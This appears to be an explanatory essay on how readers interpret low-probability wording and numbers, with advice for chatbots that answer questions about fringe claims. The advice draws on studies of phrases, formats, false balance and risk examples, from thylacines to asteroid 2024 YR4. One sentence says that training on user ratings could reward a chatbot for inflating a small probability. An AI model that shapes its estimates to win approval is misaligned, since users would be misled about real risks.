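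Rewording the forecast as a probable non-event didn't solve the problem. Juanchich and colleagues showed 802 people one of four statements about the same forecast, each attributed to the IPCC, and again asked how many of 100 scientists would agree. The averages were:

- 42 for "it is unlikely global warming will reach 3°C"
- 59 for "there is a small probability global warming will reach 3°C"
- 62 for "there is a 10–33% probability global warming will reach 3°C"
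- 40 for "it is likely that global warming will not reach 3°C".

The word "not" may have caused the last result. In a separate experiment, participants saw more scientific agreement behind "likely" forecasts without a negation, such as warming of less than 2°C, than behind the matching "unlikely" ones. That would favour calling the thylacine "almost certainly extinct" rather than "almost certainly not alive", although nobody in these experiments judged such a pair.

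These results may not carry over to fringe claims, because the climate forecasts described outcomes that scientists take seriously. Most people already believe the planet is warming, so a scientist who calls a particular rise "unlikely" may sound like a dissenter, while one who calls the Loch Ness monster unlikely sounds in line with other scientists. The last experiment, with 873 people, supports this reading. The choice of phrase had a large effect on perceived agreement when the forecast was for less warming than participants expected, and no significant effect when it was for more. If the same pattern holds for fringe claims, "unlikely" would cause little confusion among people who already doubt the claim, but a believer might take it as one side of an ongoing dispute.

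Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases for unlikely outcomes that scientific evidence supports. They think negative phrases suit claims that lack support and that readers can put aside, as in "it is unlikely that the current climate change is natural". By that reasoning, a chatbot should say that a mild symptom has "a small chance" of being something serious, since the user may need to act, but that a lake monster is "very unlikely" to exist.

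Used alone, "very unlikely" encourages readers to stop thinking about the claim, which is close to dismissal. "A small chance" leads them to think of reasons in favour, which can create false balance by making a weak claim seem stronger than it is. Teigen recommends phrasing the message in more than one way, as in "it is likely, but far from certain". For the thylacine, a chatbot could say "almost certainly extinct, though there is a very small chance that a few survive".

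### The extremity effect

People say "unlikely" stands for a probability of about 20%, but when asked to name an unlikely amount of something, they usually pick one that has never occurred. Teigen gives an example in which sea level is expected to rise by 50 to 90 cm. People completing the sentence "an improbable rise is ..." choose a figure such as 1 metre, which is outside the range and has a probability close to zero. Researchers call this the extremity effect.

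Juanchich and colleagues showed 481 people a chart of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, and tested whether they understood it. Of those who completed a sentence containing "unlikely", 60% chose an amount that no model had predicted, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Misreading the chart doesn't explain these choices, because the 86% of participants who answered every question about it correctly chose such amounts just as often as the rest. People who chose such an amount were also more likely to think that the scientist disagreed with colleagues (46% against 30%).

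"Can" and "possible" produce similar results. If tested batteries last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people say that a battery "can" last 3.5 hours and that it is "possible" for one to last that long, even when only 5–10% of the batteries did. The same people may translate "possible" as something near 50% when asked for a number. Teigen concludes that people switch between different ideas of uncertainty depending on the question.

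The effect matters whenever an unlikely claim involves an amount or a date. Suppose a chatbot says, "It is unlikely that thylacines lasted until the 1990s", and means a 20% chance. A reader might conclude that the date is later than the evidence allows, although Brook's team got dates around then from the full set of sightings. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a lake contains a monster, has no range of values to exceed, but a reader who associates "unlikely" with things that never happen may well still take it as a polite "no".

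### Word first or number first

Brackets after the phrase worked well for Wintle and colleagues, but their participants only had to say which probability the authors meant. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding ‘Unlikely (20% Likelihood)’ or ‘20% Likelihood (Unlikely)’ Outcomes*, asked what kind of outcome readers would picture. Across four experiments they compared four formats:

- a word: "unlikely"
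- a number: "20% likelihood"
- the word and then the number: "unlikely (20% likelihood)"
- the number and then the word: "20% likelihood (unlikely)".

Teigen, reviewing this research, reports that the extremity effect persists even when people get a numerical explanation of the phrase, such as "20%" next to "unlikely", and that Jenkins and colleagues therefore recommend giving the number first. The effect may persist because readers who see "unlikely" first have already pictured an extreme event before they reach the number.

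EFSA has adopted the same order. In *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) tell its staff to write "66–90% certain (likely)" rather than "likely (66–90% certain)" because, they say, English readers interpret the first version more consistently. They warn that the best order may differ in other languages.

The evidence doesn't show that a number alone is always better than a number with a word. *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?* also found that people favoured high values with both the word alone and the mixed format, but the mixed format produced more accurate estimates than the number alone. The case for putting a number beside the word is therefore stronger than the case for a particular order, which rests mainly on questions about amounts. Putting the number first is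 still a sensible default, since it takes no extra effort.

Hart and colleagues prefer "certain" to "probable" because it signals an expert judgement and not a measured frequency. But "5% certain that thylacines survive" is misleading, because it sounds like weak support for survival when the judgement is 95% in favour of extinction. They advise giving readers with little background the certainty of the more likely outcome, as in "95% certain that the thylacine is extinct". For readers who want more, they would repeat that statement, then explain why the unlikely outcome might occur and why it might not. They also ask writers to make clear that the percentage is not the share of experts who hold the view.

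### What language models mean by these words

A chatbot can mislead users if they take a phrase like "unlikely" to mean a different probability than the chatbot uses it for. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 phrases, ten times per phrase. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

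On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did, and almost exactly matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People also disagree with each other about that word, with some putting it near zero and others near 50%, so "it's possible" is an especially poor way for a chatbot to describe a fringe claim.

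The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people to most other phrases. The averages for "unlikely" and "likely" added up to 85% for people and about 96% for the models, a difference of about 11 points, or some 5 points per word if split evenly. For "very unlikely" and "very likely", the sums differed by only about 3 points. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 20% chance, a reader may take it to mean 15%.

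According to the paper's abstract, the models especially overrate negative phrases such as "unlikely", but the results support this only weakly. The extra shift averaged about 2 points, which was of borderline statistical significance, and the difference was not significant when the models had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call the finding "suggestive rather than established".

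Even the general shift between models and people depends on which human readers are used for comparison. On average, readers took "unlikely" to mean 19% and 24% in the two experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, and 22% and 29% in the two parts of the study by Wintle and colleagues. So groups of people differ from one another at least as much as the models seem to differ from people. The comparison studies also predate chatbots, as Petridis and colleagues acknowledge, so the gap for today's users could be smaller or larger.

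A further test checked whether each model agreed with itself. The researchers gave it a number, asked for a phrase that described it, and then asked separately what number the phrase stood for. If a model turns 12% into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 20%, the error is 8 points. They ran this 150 times per model:

| Model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
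| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 |

Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25. The large commercial models did well compared with that baseline, but some small ones did worse than it. Small models could also be inconsistent in their choice of phrase. When given the same number five times, Gemma4 8B used about three different phrases on average, while GPT-5.4 nearly always used the same one. Asking for an explanation sometimes introduced new errors. The open model gpt-oss-20b once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

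A model can pass this test without being calibrated, and it communicates well only if readers attach the same numbers to its phrases as the model does. The test is also too coarse for very low probabilities. A model could turn 0.5% into "very unlikely", read the phrase back as 5%, and still match GPT-5.5's average error.

Models also have to interpret other people's probability phrases, for example when summarising a report. Petridis and colleagues cite a study by Belem and colleagues which found that a model assigns a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a statement the model rates as true. People do this too, but far less. If a zoologist writes that there is "a small chance" of something the model rates as false, the model's summary might therefore sound more dismissive than the original.

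### The confidence that users infer

Users judge an answer by more than its probability phrases. The user confidence gap is the difference between a model's internal confidence in an answer, which researchers usually estimate from token probabilities, and the user's impression of how likely the answer is to be right. If 100 answers each have an internal confidence of 70% and 70 are right, but users expect 90 to be right, the gap is 20 points. A model with perfect internal calibration can still have this gap because users never see its internal confidence.

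Steyvers and colleagues (2025), whose work Petridis and colleagues summarise, found that people consistently overestimated how accurate language models' answers were. Longer explanations made users more confident, whether or not the model was more accurate. This makes it much harder to convey doubt with a word or two. If a chatbot writes five paragraphs on why the thylacine is extinct and then adds "though this isn't certain", the length of the explanation could easily outweigh the closing phrase.

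The finding concerns trust in the model's answer, so its effect on an unlikely claim depends on the answer's content. A long, confident rejection would tend to encourage dismissal, while a long review of the sightings that ends with "some may be genuine" could make survival seem better supported than it is. Shorter explanations may help in both cases, but users can tell which answers to doubt only if the wording changes with the model's confidence.

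### Hedges and disclaimers

A hedge, meaning a word or phrase that softens a claim, is informative only if the chatbot uses it at different rates for true and false claims. Suppose users ask about 1,000 odd claims, of which 50 are true, and a chatbot says "there is a small chance" about 40 of the true ones and 190 of the 950 false ones. The phrase appears for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so its likelihood ratio, the first rate divided by the second, is 4. A claim that gets the phrase has a 17% chance of being true (40 out of 230). A claim that doesn't get it has about a 1.3% chance (10 out of 770), so the phrase's absence is informative too.

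If the chatbot instead adds "but this can't be ruled out" to all 1,000 answers, the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of each claim stays at 5%. The phrase is then a disclaimer, like a printed notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. A warning on every medical answer is no more informative, because it depends only on the topic, which the user already knows.

Some phrases are too vague to make good hedges. Teigen cites the intelligence analyst Alan Barnes, who considered "it cannot be ruled out" and "risk remains" too indeterminate to be useful. In one study, people took "not certain" to mean anything from 5% to 70%. "I'm not certain" also leaves it unclear whether the evidence is weak or the speaker just doesn't know it, while "there is a small chance" is more often a statement about the world.

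Politeness makes hedges harder to interpret. Teigen describes doctors who say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often recognise the understatement. A worried user who reads "there is a small chance that this is serious" might likewise assume the chatbot is being tactful and conclude that the chance is large. Adding a number to the phrase makes this misreading less likely.

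A number can also make a phrase useful when it would be useless alone. One of Teigen's own suggestions is a forecast that sea level will "very likely (*p* = 0.90)" rise by 60 to 90 cm, followed by a remark that a higher or lower rise "cannot be ruled out". Readers already know from the number that the chance of a rise outside that range is 10%, so the vague phrase only has to draw their attention to it.

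## Numbers for low probability and how readers take them

A writer who gives a number must also choose a format for it. The lake animal in the sonar example had a probability of about 0.02% after one echo. The table shows that figure in several common formats.

| Format | The lake animal's chance |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.02% |
| Decimal | 0.0002 |
| 1 in X | 1 in 5,000 |
| Frequency with a fixed denominator | 2 in 10,000 |
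| Odds | 4,999 to 1 against |
| Comparison | slightly less than the chance of twelve heads in a row |

Readers can make a different mistake with each format. Misreading one zero in 0.02% changes the probability tenfold. In the "1 in X" format, a bigger number means a smaller chance, so people can easily mistake 1 in 5,000 for a larger chance than 1 in 500. A fixed denominator avoids this, since 2 in 10,000 is obviously less than 20 in 10,000, but it has to be large enough for the least likely claim in the answer. Reading odds as a probability matters little when the chance is this low, because 4,999 to 1 against means 1 in 5,000, which is almost the same as 1 in 4,999. It matters more for larger probabilities. Someone who reads 3 to 1 against as 1 in 3 has overestimated a 1 in 4 chance.

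*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a study by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood weather forecasts better when they were given as probabilities rather than frequencies. Researchers had long thought the opposite. One possible reason for the result is that a frequency refers to a group of similar cases, while a forecast for tomorrow is about a single day. The same problem arises with a single lake, where "2 in 10,000" leaves the reader wondering 10,000 of what.

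Comparisons can make a number easier to grasp. *The Improbability Scale* proposes replacing a small probability p with −log₁₀(p), so that each extra point means ten times less likely. The lake animal would score 3.7, between the chance that a person's birthday falls tomorrow (2.6) and the chance of a royal flush in the next five cards (5.8).

The comparison has to be exact, though. Being struck by lightning in a given year is 5.4 on the same scale, or about 1 in 250,000. Over 80 years, that adds up to about 1 in 3,000. The Forecasting Research Institute gave survey participants a figure of about 1 in 300,000 for the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. "About as likely as lightning" could therefore mean either of two lifetime risks that differ by a factor of 100.

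### "1 in 20" and "5 in 100"

People tend to think "1 in 20" is a bigger chance than "5 in 100". *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011) reported this effect in seven experiments, in which "1 in 200" also seemed bigger and more alarming than "5 in 1000". Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues ran five replications in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (2014), and three found no statistically significant effect. When they combined their results with the earlier ones, covering 1,131 people, the effect was 0.42 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.54). They concluded that the effect is real but smaller than earlier estimates. People who were good with numbers were just as prone to it.

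In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) tested the effect with real money. They gave British participants £1 and a choice between losing 5p for certain and entering a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. The average loss is the same either way. Some participants read that the chance of losing was "1 in 20", and others read "5 in 100".

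| Description of the lottery | Chose lottery, "1 in 20" | Chose lottery, "5 in 100" | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only, rated first | 52% | 68% | No |
| Chance only | 60% | 75% | No |
| Tickets in a bowl, rated first | 44% | 62% | Yes |
| Tickets in a bowl | 29% | 46% | Yes |
| Tickets with a picture, rated first | 66% | 69% | No |
| Tickets with a picture | 47% | 68% | Yes |
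| As above, certain loss of 6p | 55% | 73% | Yes |
| As above, certain loss of 7p | 74% | 70% | No |

"Rated first" means that participants judged how high the chance of losing was before they chose. Each row represents about 130 people, and none of the significant results is strong on its own. But seven of the eight differences are in the same direction, and on average "1 in 20" made people 13 percentage points less likely to enter the lottery. The effect disappeared when avoiding the lottery cost 7p, so it may matter mainly when a decision is close.

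The picture showed every ticket, with the losing ones in red. People who saw it rated the two chances about equally, but the picture didn't remove the effect on choices. A chatbot could draw 20 tickets for a 5% chance, but for a 0.02% chance it would need to draw 5,000 to show one losing ticket.

Nobody has fully explained the effect. Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, found that people could more easily picture a "1 in X" ratio and think of examples, but a ratio such as "3 in X" had no such advantage.

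An older finding, the ratio bias, goes in the opposite direction. When people can win a prize by drawing a red jelly bean, they tend to prefer a tray with 30 red beans out of 100 to one with 3 out of 10, although the chances are equal. A common explanation is denominator neglect, which means paying more attention to the number of red beans than to the total. That would make "5 in 100" seem bigger than "1 in 20". Pighin and colleagues say that researchers still don't know when each effect is stronger.

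The "1 in X" effect has also appeared with a probability close to the lake animal's. In one study that Pighin and colleagues cite, people were less willing to holiday in a country where "1 in 3811" people had tested positive for Covid-19 than in one where "26 out of 100,000" had, although both rates are about 0.026%. A chatbot that compares several unlikely claims should therefore use one format for all of them, or some may seem more likely only because of the format.

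### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

The format of a question can also change the probability that people report. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

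The graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed members of the same sample ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
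| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. Both the answer format and the list of examples had changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Both sets of answers may be unreliable. People tend to avoid percentages below 1 even when they know they can use them, so somebody who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may still write 1% or 2%. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist about AI before putting the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%. The listed examples may also have influenced the "1 in X" answers. When the institute removed the examples with the lowest probabilities, several people chose the lowest one still on the list. Karger said this could mean they were badly calibrated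 or were only trying to say the risk was very low.

People probably didn't believe either number before they were asked. The format changed the size of the two estimates much more than the ratio between them. The median for all causes was 2.5 times the median for AI in one format and twice the median for AI in the other. The graduates may have believed something like "extinction is very unlikely, and AI accounts for a good part of the risk", without a firm idea of how many zeros to use. A better test of belief would be whether people act differently depending on which format they answered in. Karger said their views about what to do might vary a lot with the format or not at all.

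The superforecasters gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction from any cause, and the experts gave 6%. Their answers may depend less on the format because they have more practice with probabilities or with the subject, but Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second method on them.

Examples can also improve an estimate. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. Karger pointed out that one success doesn't show that examples help on average. But researchers can test formats on questions with known answers, like this one, and then use the best format for questions that nobody can check.

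The response format also matters in studies of chatbots. If people rate a fringe claim in whole percentages before and after a conversation, a fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000 may not show up.

### False precision and ranges

A number with too many digits implies knowledge that nobody has. If a chatbot puts the lake animal's chance at 0.0198%, a reader may assume that someone has measured it, when it rests on a guess about how many lakes contain monsters. "Very roughly 1 in 5,000" or a range is more honest, but readers have to work out what a range means.

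Readers may take a chance given as "0.01 to 0.1%" as a pair of firm limits, as the most plausible values, or as different answers from two experts. The range also doesn't show the best estimate. Its arithmetic mean is 0.055%, but its geometric mean is about 0.03%. Hart and colleagues distinguish precise probabilities from approximate ones, but say there is little evidence on how best to communicate either. Until there is more, a chatbot can avoid most of the ambiguity by writing "about 0.03%, though a reasonable estimate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.1%".

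Scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues use the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons to illustrate the danger of failing to state uncertainty clearly. An official review found that the public version removed warnings about the intelligence or left them unclear. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons programmes.

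In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating the uncertainty in a figure affects trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure with a numerical range, and others read a verbal warning that the figure might be somewhat higher or lower. Both groups noticed the uncertainty. The range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all, while the verbal warning reduced it more. The experiments used facts such as unemployment and migration figures, so they support adding a range to an estimate but don't show how readers react to a range of very small probabilities.

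*Low Probability, Low Credibility* (Neto, 2023) found that people judged a source less credible when it gave a lower estimate, even after the analysis accounted for their own beliefs. The result held for experts, students and online participants. A chatbot that truthfully says 0.02% might therefore seem less trustworthy than one that says 2%, and training on users' ratings could reward the inflated number.

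In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) replicated an earlier finding that forecasters who gave a low probability for an event that then happened kept more credibility if they had used a number instead of a word. If someone found a living thylacine, "about 1%" would probably look better in hindsight than "very unlikely".

### Several small numbers in place of one

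Answers about unlikely claims often list the ways the claim could be true. Tversky and Koehler found that dividing a possibility into cases made it seem more probable, but they did not give a probability for each case. Giving each case its own small probability can make the possibility seem less probable, which Karmarkar and Kupor named the unlikelihood effect.

In one experiment, all participants read that people had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single kind of flea caused all the infections. The other read that seven kinds each accounted for a small part of that 58%, such as 8% or 10%. The total was the same, but the second group rated infection as less likely.

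Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original 13 experiments and found that a minority of people produced much of the effect. In most experiments, the majority of people who saw several small numbers still answered close to the correct total, but a few gave very low answers that pulled down the average.

To find out why, they repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. In the group that read about seven fleas, 61% mentioned the 58% total, compared with 84% of the other group. People who mentioned the total showed no significant effect (0.10 standard deviations), and those who didn't showed a large one (1.17). Some had averaged the seven numbers, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them.

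Confusion may not fully explain the effect, which was still 0.40 among people whose answers showed that they understood the problem. Everyone also explained their answer after giving it, so some may have invented a reason for a low number they had chosen on instinct, as Ingendahl and colleagues acknowledge.

The effect could do harm in medical answers. Suppose a symptom has five possible serious causes, each with a 2% chance, and only one can be present. The chance of something serious is 10%, but a user who averages the numbers will think it is 2%. The chatbot should state the 10% total first and then list the causes.

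### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile reported a new asteroid, 2024 YR4. It was roughly 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and had a very small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. In early 2025, millions of people watched the estimated probability change from day to day. NASA's estimates changed as follows:

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | As "1 in X" |
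|---|---|---|
| Late January | just over 1% | about 1 in 80 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 1 in 32 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 1 in 67 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | about 1 in 360 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 1 in 25,000 |

The European Space Agency (ESA) made its own calculations, which peaked at 2.8%.

A simplified example shows why the number rose before it collapsed. Early observations determine an asteroid's orbit only roughly, so its possible positions on the day of the possible impact form a long, thin strip. Suppose the strip is 1,280,000 km long, every position on it is equally likely, and the Earth, about 12,800 km across, lies somewhere along it. The chance of impact is 12,800 ÷ 1,280,000, or 1%. If new observations shorten the strip to 400,000 km, the chance rises to 12,800 ÷ 400,000, or 3.2%, if the Earth is still inside it, and falls to zero if the Earth is outside.

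At the 1% stage, the Earth has about a 31% chance of staying inside the shorter strip (400,000 ÷ 1,280,000). If it does, the estimate rises to 3.2%; otherwise it falls to zero. The average of the possible new estimates is still 1% (0.31 × 3.2% + 0.69 × 0%). A fall to zero is the most likely change, but that doesn't justify lowering the estimate in advance, because the smaller chance of a rise exactly balances it. For a real asteroid, positions near the middle of the strip are more likely than those at the ends. As the Earth's place moves from the middle towards an end, the probability falls in steps, as NASA's estimate did.

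ESA explained in January that an asteroid's chance of impact often rises at first and then drops quickly to zero. It also gave the chance that this asteroid would pass safely, which was nearly 99%. NASA and ESA both rated the asteroid 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. According to the scale's description of level 3, new observations will most likely lower the rating to 0. When the estimate peaked at 3.1%, NASA correctly noted that this was the highest chance of impact it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. That comparison may have made an impact sound more likely than "a 97% chance of a miss" would have.

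The later fall doesn't show that 3.1% was wrong, since about 97 in 100 such estimates should eventually drop to zero. There have also been far too few estimates this high to check them against outcomes. The asteroid Apophis reached 2.7% in December 2004 before further observations ruled out that impact, but two misses are the expected result of two chances of about 3%. Confidence in the figure has to come from the orbit calculation, which astronomers have tested on many other objects.

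A chatbot whose training data ended in mid-February 2025 could still tell a user that the asteroid 2024 YR4 has a 3% chance of hitting the Earth. That estimate was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it soon changed. When a probability changes this quickly, the answer should include the date of the estimate.

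## How much weight an answer should give an unlikely view

An answer can state a small probability accurately and still mislead through the space it gives each side. If a chatbot gives a claim a 1% probability and then writes equal paragraphs for and against it, a reader may forget the 1% and remember only a debate. Journalists have long faced this problem because their profession expects them to quote both sides of a dispute.

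### Balance in climate reporting

The best-known evidence comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), which examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. The two researchers sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories that contained the phrase "global warming" and classified each relevant story by how it treated the claim that humans contribute to the warming. In a trial run, they classified stories independently and agreed 93% of the time.

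| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Presented only the case that it exists | 5.9% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised that it exists | 35.3% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.6% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised doubt | 6.2% |

In 1988 and 1989, most stories emphasised the human contribution. Balanced stories became common in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report, and stayed common while the IPCC grew more confident. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to politics and to a small group of sceptics who became regular sources.

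Those figures are now old, but McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, counted 808 citations of the 2004 paper since 2016, and say that many use it as evidence of a continuing problem. Their own study covered 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles that took a position on the causes of climate change, 90% reflected the scientific consensus, 5.6% gave human and natural causes equal weight, and 4.2% denied or played down the human role. The share of accurate articles ranged across years from 82% in 2010 to 96% in 2015, and across newspapers from 71% at Canada's *National Post* to 97% at the *Toronto Star*.

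The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the later one included letters and editorials and counted an article as accurate if it took human-caused warming for granted. Some other research found the problem persisted in places. McAllister and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that three American newspapers gave about twice as much coverage to press releases opposing climate action as to those calling for it. Still, a chatbot that said "newspapers give climate sceptics equal time" would be repeating a finding about the 1990s.

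### Readers who see the numbers

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether balanced articles mislead people, which counting the articles doesn't show. Every participant saw exactly how many experts were on each side, which should have made them hard to mislead.

In three experiments, Americans estimated the overall scores that a review website had given to ten unnamed films. Critics agreed that five were good and were divided about the other five, the mediocre ones. Everyone saw a table of how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. Some people also read one excerpt each from the most positive and the most negative review, labeled as such. They distinguished the good films from the mediocre ones less sharply, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments. The effect was largest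 in the experiment where participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them read it. There, the average estimate for a good film was 84.0 with the excerpts and 88.9 without them, while the estimates for mediocre films hardly differed.

Koehler then gave 393 people a statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-efficiency rules for cars, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read a short comment from an economist on each side. Everyone then judged how far the panel agreed, partly by estimating the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion. For the carbon tax statement, that chance is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%.

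The comments lowered perceived agreement substantially on statements that nearly all the economists accepted, and very little on statements that divided them. People who read the comments were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on the widely accepted statements to guide government policy. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments made no detectable difference to perceived agreement.

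One possible explanation is that people don't take enough account of how a comment was selected. The dissenting comment on the carbon tax came from the 2% who disagreed, but it took up half the comment space. Koehler measured what people thought the experts believed, not people's own beliefs, and chose subjects on which few participants would have strong opinions. The effect could be smaller for readers who already reject the minority view, and larger in ordinary reading, where a vivid quotation may appear beside a dull sentence about the consensus.

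### What the remedies correct

The usual remedy is a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence describing how evidence or expert opinion is distributed between views. The BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR have asked journalists to make that distribution clear. Such a statement lets a journalist report a dissenting view without implying that experts are evenly split.

Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested statements about the scientific consensus in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise, and even when a climate scientist's view accompanied it. People who then read a statement about the broader consensus did not lower their estimates, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientific view. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate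 Change Reporting* (2021) more cautiously says that such a statement weakened the contrarian view's effects.

This result seems to conflict with Koehler's, but the studies made different comparisons. All of Koehler's participants knew the distribution of expert opinion, so the experiments measured how the opposing comments affected people who already had that information. The weight-of-evidence statement probably gave many of Imundo and Rapp's participants new information. Such a statement can therefore be much better than none without fully offsetting a pair of opposing quotations.

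Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested two other ways of showing the weight of evidence. In three experiments, 887 people, nearly all students in Germany, read about an invented disease and its vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion in which at least one guest attacked the vaccine. In some versions, five guests supported vaccination and one opposed it, instead of three on each side. Some participants read a general explanation of false balance before the discussion (a "forewarning"), and in some versions a supporter of vaccination answered the attack (a "rebuttal").

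The table shows how much each measure reduced the damage in the two larger experiments. Each figure is the share of the variation in people's changes of view that the measure explains, excluding the effects of the other measures.

| Measure and experiment | Attitude to the vaccine | Intention to get it | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five guests against one, second | 0.1% (not significant) | under 0.1% (not significant) | 0.4% (not significant) |
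| Five guests against one, third | 0.5% (not significant) | 0.6% (not significant) | 0.2% (not significant) |
| Forewarning, second | 1.9% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Forewarning, third | 0.3% (not significant) | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Rebuttal, second | 5.9% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Rebuttal, third | 11.6% | 12.9% | 15.4% |

Outnumbering the opponent had no reliable effect, although about four in five viewers could recall exactly how many guests were on each side. A ratio of five to one also greatly overrepresents a view that 3% of experts hold, because it gives that view 17% of the seats. The forewarning described false balance in general and left viewers to decide whether the discussion was an example. It helped a little, but viewers who read it were still less favourable to the vaccine after the discussion than before. Answering the attack directly helped most, but it didn't undo all of the damage.

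### Wikipedia's due-weight rule

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have to decide how much space to give minority views in millions of articles. Their policy on neutrality includes a rule called due weight, under which an article should cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. A view's popularity with the public, or with Wikipedia's editors, doesn't count. The policy includes a test that Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, set out in 2003:

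- If most experts hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works.
- If a significant minority hold it, an editor should easily be able to name prominent supporters.
- If only a tiny minority hold it, the view doesn't belong on Wikipedia, except perhaps in an article about a related side topic.

How much space a view should get also depends on the subject of the article. Wikipedia's article on the Earth doesn't discuss the modern belief that the Earth is flat, but Wikipedia describes that belief at length elsewhere. An article about a minority view can explain it in detail, as long as it also makes clear what most experts think and doesn't retell the whole subject from the minority's point of view.

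Volunteer editors who may know little about a subject can apply this rule because it doesn't require them to judge the evidence. But it also repeats any mistake in the sources. Wales's test excludes a tiny minority's view even if it is true. That is reasonable for an encyclopedia that summarises published knowledge, but a chatbot user who asks whether a claim might be true wants an estimate of how likely it is. In the spring of 2020, an editor who followed the rule would have found many reputable sources that treated a laboratory origin of COVID-19 as a conspiracy theory.

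### The origin of COVID-19

The first known outbreak of COVID-19 was in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a market that sold live wild animals and an institute that studied bat coronaviruses. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in the medical journal *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. A month later, the biologist Kristian Andersen and four colleagues wrote in *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. When a senator raised the possibility of a laboratory origin, the *Washington Post* accused him in a headline of repeating a conspiracy theory that was "already debunked".

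Much of this coverage treated three claims as one: that somebody built the virus as a weapon, that researchers modified it in ordinary experiments, and that a natural virus infected a worker who was collecting or studying it. Much of the argument in Andersen's paper concerned the virus's genome, which he and his co-authors said did not look engineered. That is evidence against deliberate modification, but an unmodified virus would have the same genome whether it reached people through a laboratory worker or a market animal, so the likelihood ratio between those two routes is close to 1.

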